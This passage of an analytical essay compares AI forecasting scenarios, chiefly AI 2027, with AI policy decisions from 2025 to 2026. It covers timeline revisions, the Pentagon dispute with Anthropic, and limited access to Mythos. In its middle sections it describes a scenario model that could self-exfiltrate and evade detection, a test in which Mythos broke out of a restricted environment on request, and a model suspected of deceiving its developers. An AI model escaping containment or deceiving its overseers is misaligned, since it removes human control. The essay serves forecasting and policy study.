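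FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compared passages of the scenario with the news a year after publication. Its forecasters had contributed to the timeline forecasts published with the scenario, so they were not outsiders, but they had been the most sceptical of the group. They were struck by how much of the news resembled the scenario, and moved their date for an AI that outperforms the best company programmers from 2032 to 2031. Of all the reviews, theirs comes closest to comparing decisions, but they counted resemblances and did not check whether the scenario had named the right actor or the alternative that the actor rejected.

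### The date of the vote moves by 21 months

The writers' forecasts have shifted both later and earlier. A footnote to *AI 2027* gives their median dates for AGI at publication as 2028 to 2035, with 2027 as the most likely year. Their forecasts moved later during 2025. By April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

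The largest change came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI might account for 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given such a speed-up by November less than a 4% chance.

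This is ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected AI to make work on algorithms 1.9 times faster by the end of 2026. They thought algorithms and computing power each contribute about half of progress, so overall progress would be only about 1.45 times faster. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the AI-driven speed-up is now five months ahead of the scenario. All of them think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development.

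These grades give very different dates for the committee's vote. The scenario places the vote 30 months after its publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the vote would come after 46 months, in February 2029. If events ran five months ahead of the scenario, it would come in May 2027. The two dates are 21 months apart, although the same group made both gradings, nine months apart. The comparison is rough, because the 65% averages many measures and the five months refers to one. But a planner who needed two years to set up the committee would have thought in February 2026 that there was enough time, and by November it would have been too late to start.

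It made as much sense in February as in November to ask whether to keep using an AI system that might be working against its developers while a rival was close behind.

### Eight choices that plausibly mattered

No independent group seems to have compiled a reference list of decisions for these years. The list below is a first attempt, and it fails the standard set out earlier because whoever compiled it already knew both the events and the scenarios. Each entry includes a way the decision could have gone differently.

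1. **The Pentagon contract.** In July 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic signed a contract worth $200 million, according to FutureSearch. They could have settled how the military might use Anthropic's models before they signed, or walked away.
2. **California's safety law.** It took effect in January 2026. The state could have left companies' safety frameworks voluntary.
3. **The supply-chain label.** In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop certain limits on military use, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The government could simply have given the work to OpenAI, which accepted the terms.
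4. **The promise to stop alone.** In the same month Anthropic dropped its promise to stop unilaterally. It could have kept the promise and accepted the risk of losing ground.
5. **Limited access to Mythos.** In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model, which had found thousands of serious software flaws, to about 40 organisations for defensive work. It could have released the model to everybody or kept it entirely to itself.
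6. **The voluntary framework.** A June 2026 executive order called for a framework under which the American government sees top models up to 30 days before release. The President could have asked Congress for a binding rule, or done nothing.
7. **The export-control order.** On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and allowed them back on 1 July. It could have left them on sale.
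8. **Whether to keep models internal.** In November 2026 staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether future models should stay inside the company. Nobody has settled this.

The account of the framework and the export-control order comes from Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), which describes the result as a licensing system in practice, though the executive order disclaims any licence requirement. Axios reported the debate among staff in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026).

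The next table provisionally matches these choices to the three narratives. "Yes" means the narrative contains the same kind of choice by the same kind of actor. "Topic" means it covers the subject but has a different choice or actor. *Situational Awareness* is judged only on the two choices described above.

| Choice | *What 2026 looks like* (provisional) | *Situational Awareness* (provisional) | *AI 2027* (provisional) |
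|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contract, July 2025 | No | Topic | Yes, for late 2026 |
| California's safety law, January 2026 | No | No | No |
| Supply-chain label, February 2026 | No | Topic | Topic |
| Promise to stop alone, February 2026 | No | No | Yes, for September 2027 |
| Limited access to Mythos, April 2026 | No | No | Yes, for January 2027 |
| Voluntary framework, June 2026 | No | Topic | Topic |
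| Export-control order, June 2026 | Topic | Topic | Topic |
| Whether to keep models internal, November 2026 | No | No | Yes, for January 2027 |

Under the strict rule, the 2025 scenario matches four of the eight choices and the other two narratives match none. Under the loose rule, the 2025 scenario matches seven, *Situational Awareness* four and the 2021 essay one. The older narratives had to look further ahead, so the comparison is not fair to them. The 2021 essay's only match pairs its export controls on chips with the Commerce Department's order on finished models.

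The four strict matches are weaker than they look. Two of them, on Mythos and on keeping models internal, match the same fork in the story, where OpenBrain withholds Agent-2. Counting them as one leaves three matches out of seven. The story presents the contract as an event and describes no alternative to it. When Anthropic changed its policy in February, it was deciding what to promise, with no crisis under way, whereas OpenBrain's leaders face a model that may be deceiving them.

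Six of the eight choices involve Anthropic, all eight are American, and only one dates from 2025. Much of the evidence also comes from FutureSearch, whose forecasters were looking for events that resembled the story. A list compiled in Brussels or Beijing from government records would probably include choices that no column in the table matches. Nobody has made a comparison list from the headlines of April 2025. One would probably have included new state laws on AI, since California's governor had vetoed a well-publicised safety bill the previous September. State laws are the one choice the scenario missed altogether. Its writers mention them only in a footnote, as something the White House could block on OpenBrain's behalf.

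### What the scenario got right and wrong about the actors

The closest match is the decision about Mythos. In the story, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to copy itself and evade detection if it escaped, and the company decides not to release it. FutureSearch points out that Anthropic's researchers, like OpenBrain's, found that hacking skill had emerged from general training in programming and reasoning. In one test, Mythos broke out of a restricted environment, as the researchers had asked it to, and emailed one of them.

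The options were different, however. In AI 2027, OpenBrain tells only a small circle about its model and holds it back, largely to use it for research. Anthropic announced Mythos and shared it with companies that maintain widely used software. AI 2027 did not include limited release to defenders, a third option that is probably better than either of its two. A security agency relying on a map that listed only "release" and "withhold" would have prepared for the wrong question, because it needed to work out which companies should be among the 40 given access.

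The Pentagon dispute also only partly fits the scenario, in which the government grows closer to the leading company while some staff who worry about AI safety lose their positions in May 2027. FutureSearch compares this with the treatment of Anthropic, but in 2026 the government punished the company itself for insisting on limits, rather than individuals inside a favoured company. According to FutureSearch, the Pentagon also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic remove its safeguards. In the scenario, the President uses the same law to give one company its rivals' computing power, so the threat probably belongs on the reference list as a near miss.

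*AI 2027* treats the American executive as basically the only actor that could stop OpenBrain, explaining in a footnote that Congress and the courts would be too slow, too divided or deferential, and too poorly informed. In the dispute with Anthropic, however, a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, blocked the supply-chain label and called it illegal retaliation for the company's speech. But in September 2026, an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). *AI 2027* underestimated how quickly courts could act, though the later ruling fits its prediction that they would be deferential.

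The story was least accurate about dates. All three distinct choices came earlier than it predicted. Anthropic signed its Pentagon contract more than a year before OpenBrain does, limited access to Mythos nine months earlier, and settled its policy on stopping alone 19 months earlier. Chip controls also came earlier than in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay.

AI abilities were behind the scenario's schedule for most of this period, but stretching its timeline to match would have made its date for this decision less accurate. OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 21 months after the scenario's publication. At 65% of the pace, that becomes 32 months, or December 2027. Anthropic made its decision after 12 months. Perhaps people decide before the abilities arrive because they respond to what they expect from AI. Three or four cases are too few to be sure, but they suggest preparing for decisions well before the dates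 a scenario gives.

### Forks that nobody can score yet

Most of the decision points in the 2025 scenario are still in the future. Nobody knows yet whether a joint committee will vote on a dangerous model, whether a President will merge the American companies, or whether Washington and Beijing will agree on a pause. *Situational Awareness* expects a government project by 2028, so that could also still happen.

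Two of the scenario's choices should already have happened, both in China. Nothing public shows that China's leader has ordered companies to pool their AI work, and in mid-2026 DeepSeek and Alibaba were still releasing separate models. But the companies in the story merge over a year, so separate releases don't rule out such an order. FutureSearch noted in April that China had been much less prominent than in the story, or at least that little was known about it. Outsiders may never learn whether Chinese leaders debated stealing a model now or later, so a judge should list that choice as unknown, not as a miss.

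Some later forks may never arise. If three companies stay within two months of one another, no single committee will hold the power that OpenBrain's does, and the October vote will have no real counterpart. The scoring rules leave such forks out, so most of a map could go unscored without any penalty to its writers. A judge should therefore also record how many of a map's forks depended on an assumption that failed.

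Planners can watch for three developments that come before the vote in the story: AI systems take over most research inside one company, tests show signs of deception that nobody can interpret with confidence, and officials gain a formal role in the company's management. The last is the most useful signpost because it would reveal the decision-makers while there is still time to influence them.

Lifland and colleagues now think the decision to slow down is urgent. They want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, before any company trains AI that can replace its best researchers. If they are right that such AI will probably arrive in 2027, the verification technology needed for the agreement should already be under construction.

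### Does the story help to start the race?

Critics often say that scenarios like these encourage the race they describe. An American official who reads that China will pool its AI companies, steal an American model and narrow the gap to two months might conclude that the United States must hurry. Chinese officials would notice, and an actual race would follow.

The charge is easiest to make against *Situational Awareness*, because Aschenbrenner combined a forecast of the race with advice on how America could win it. One reader who discussed the essay in 2026 saw no evidence that China was racing. Another thought Chinese companies had become much more competitive since 2024, even allowing for what they had copied, but found little sign of a national push. That reader had the impression that spending on AI was far lower in China than in the United States, and that the Chinese government was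 delaying imports of advanced chips to help its own manufacturers.

*AI 2027* answers the charge in a footnote. It says that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy, but "We emphatically are not doing this", and that its writers hope the events they describe will not happen. *AI 2027* also opens by stating that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation". Its writers say they disagree with many of the choices in both endings, though they prefer slowing down to racing.

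Their later work supports this. AI Futures Project published a plan called *AI 2040* in July 2026 and proposals for pacing American AI development in August, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. Lifland and colleagues also cite the risk of Chinese spying as a reason for restraint. They think China could probably steal the recipe for a model that replaces human researchers, so an American company that builds one may enable China to build one too.

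But the charge is about what readers do, and the footnote only covers what the writers intended. The story gives readers some reason not to race. China wants an arms control treaty in August 2027, and American officials ignore it. In December China wants a mutual slowdown, and the two governments do nothing. A careful reader will notice these two chances to stop, but a hurried reader will probably remember the stolen model and the two-month gap, which are more vivid than a failed negotiation. Even in the hopeful ending, the President chooses in February 2028 to beat China, before any deal.

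There seems to be no public evidence, such as a memo or testimony citing the scenario, that an official has sped up AI development because of it. The charge is plausible but unproven. It is strongest for the parts of the story about China, where the writers had the least information and American readers are least able to notice a mistake.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors promised prizes for the best alternative scenarios. An equally detailed scenario in which Beijing does not race would answer the charge better than the footnote does, because officials could compare the two and look for signposts that would distinguish them.
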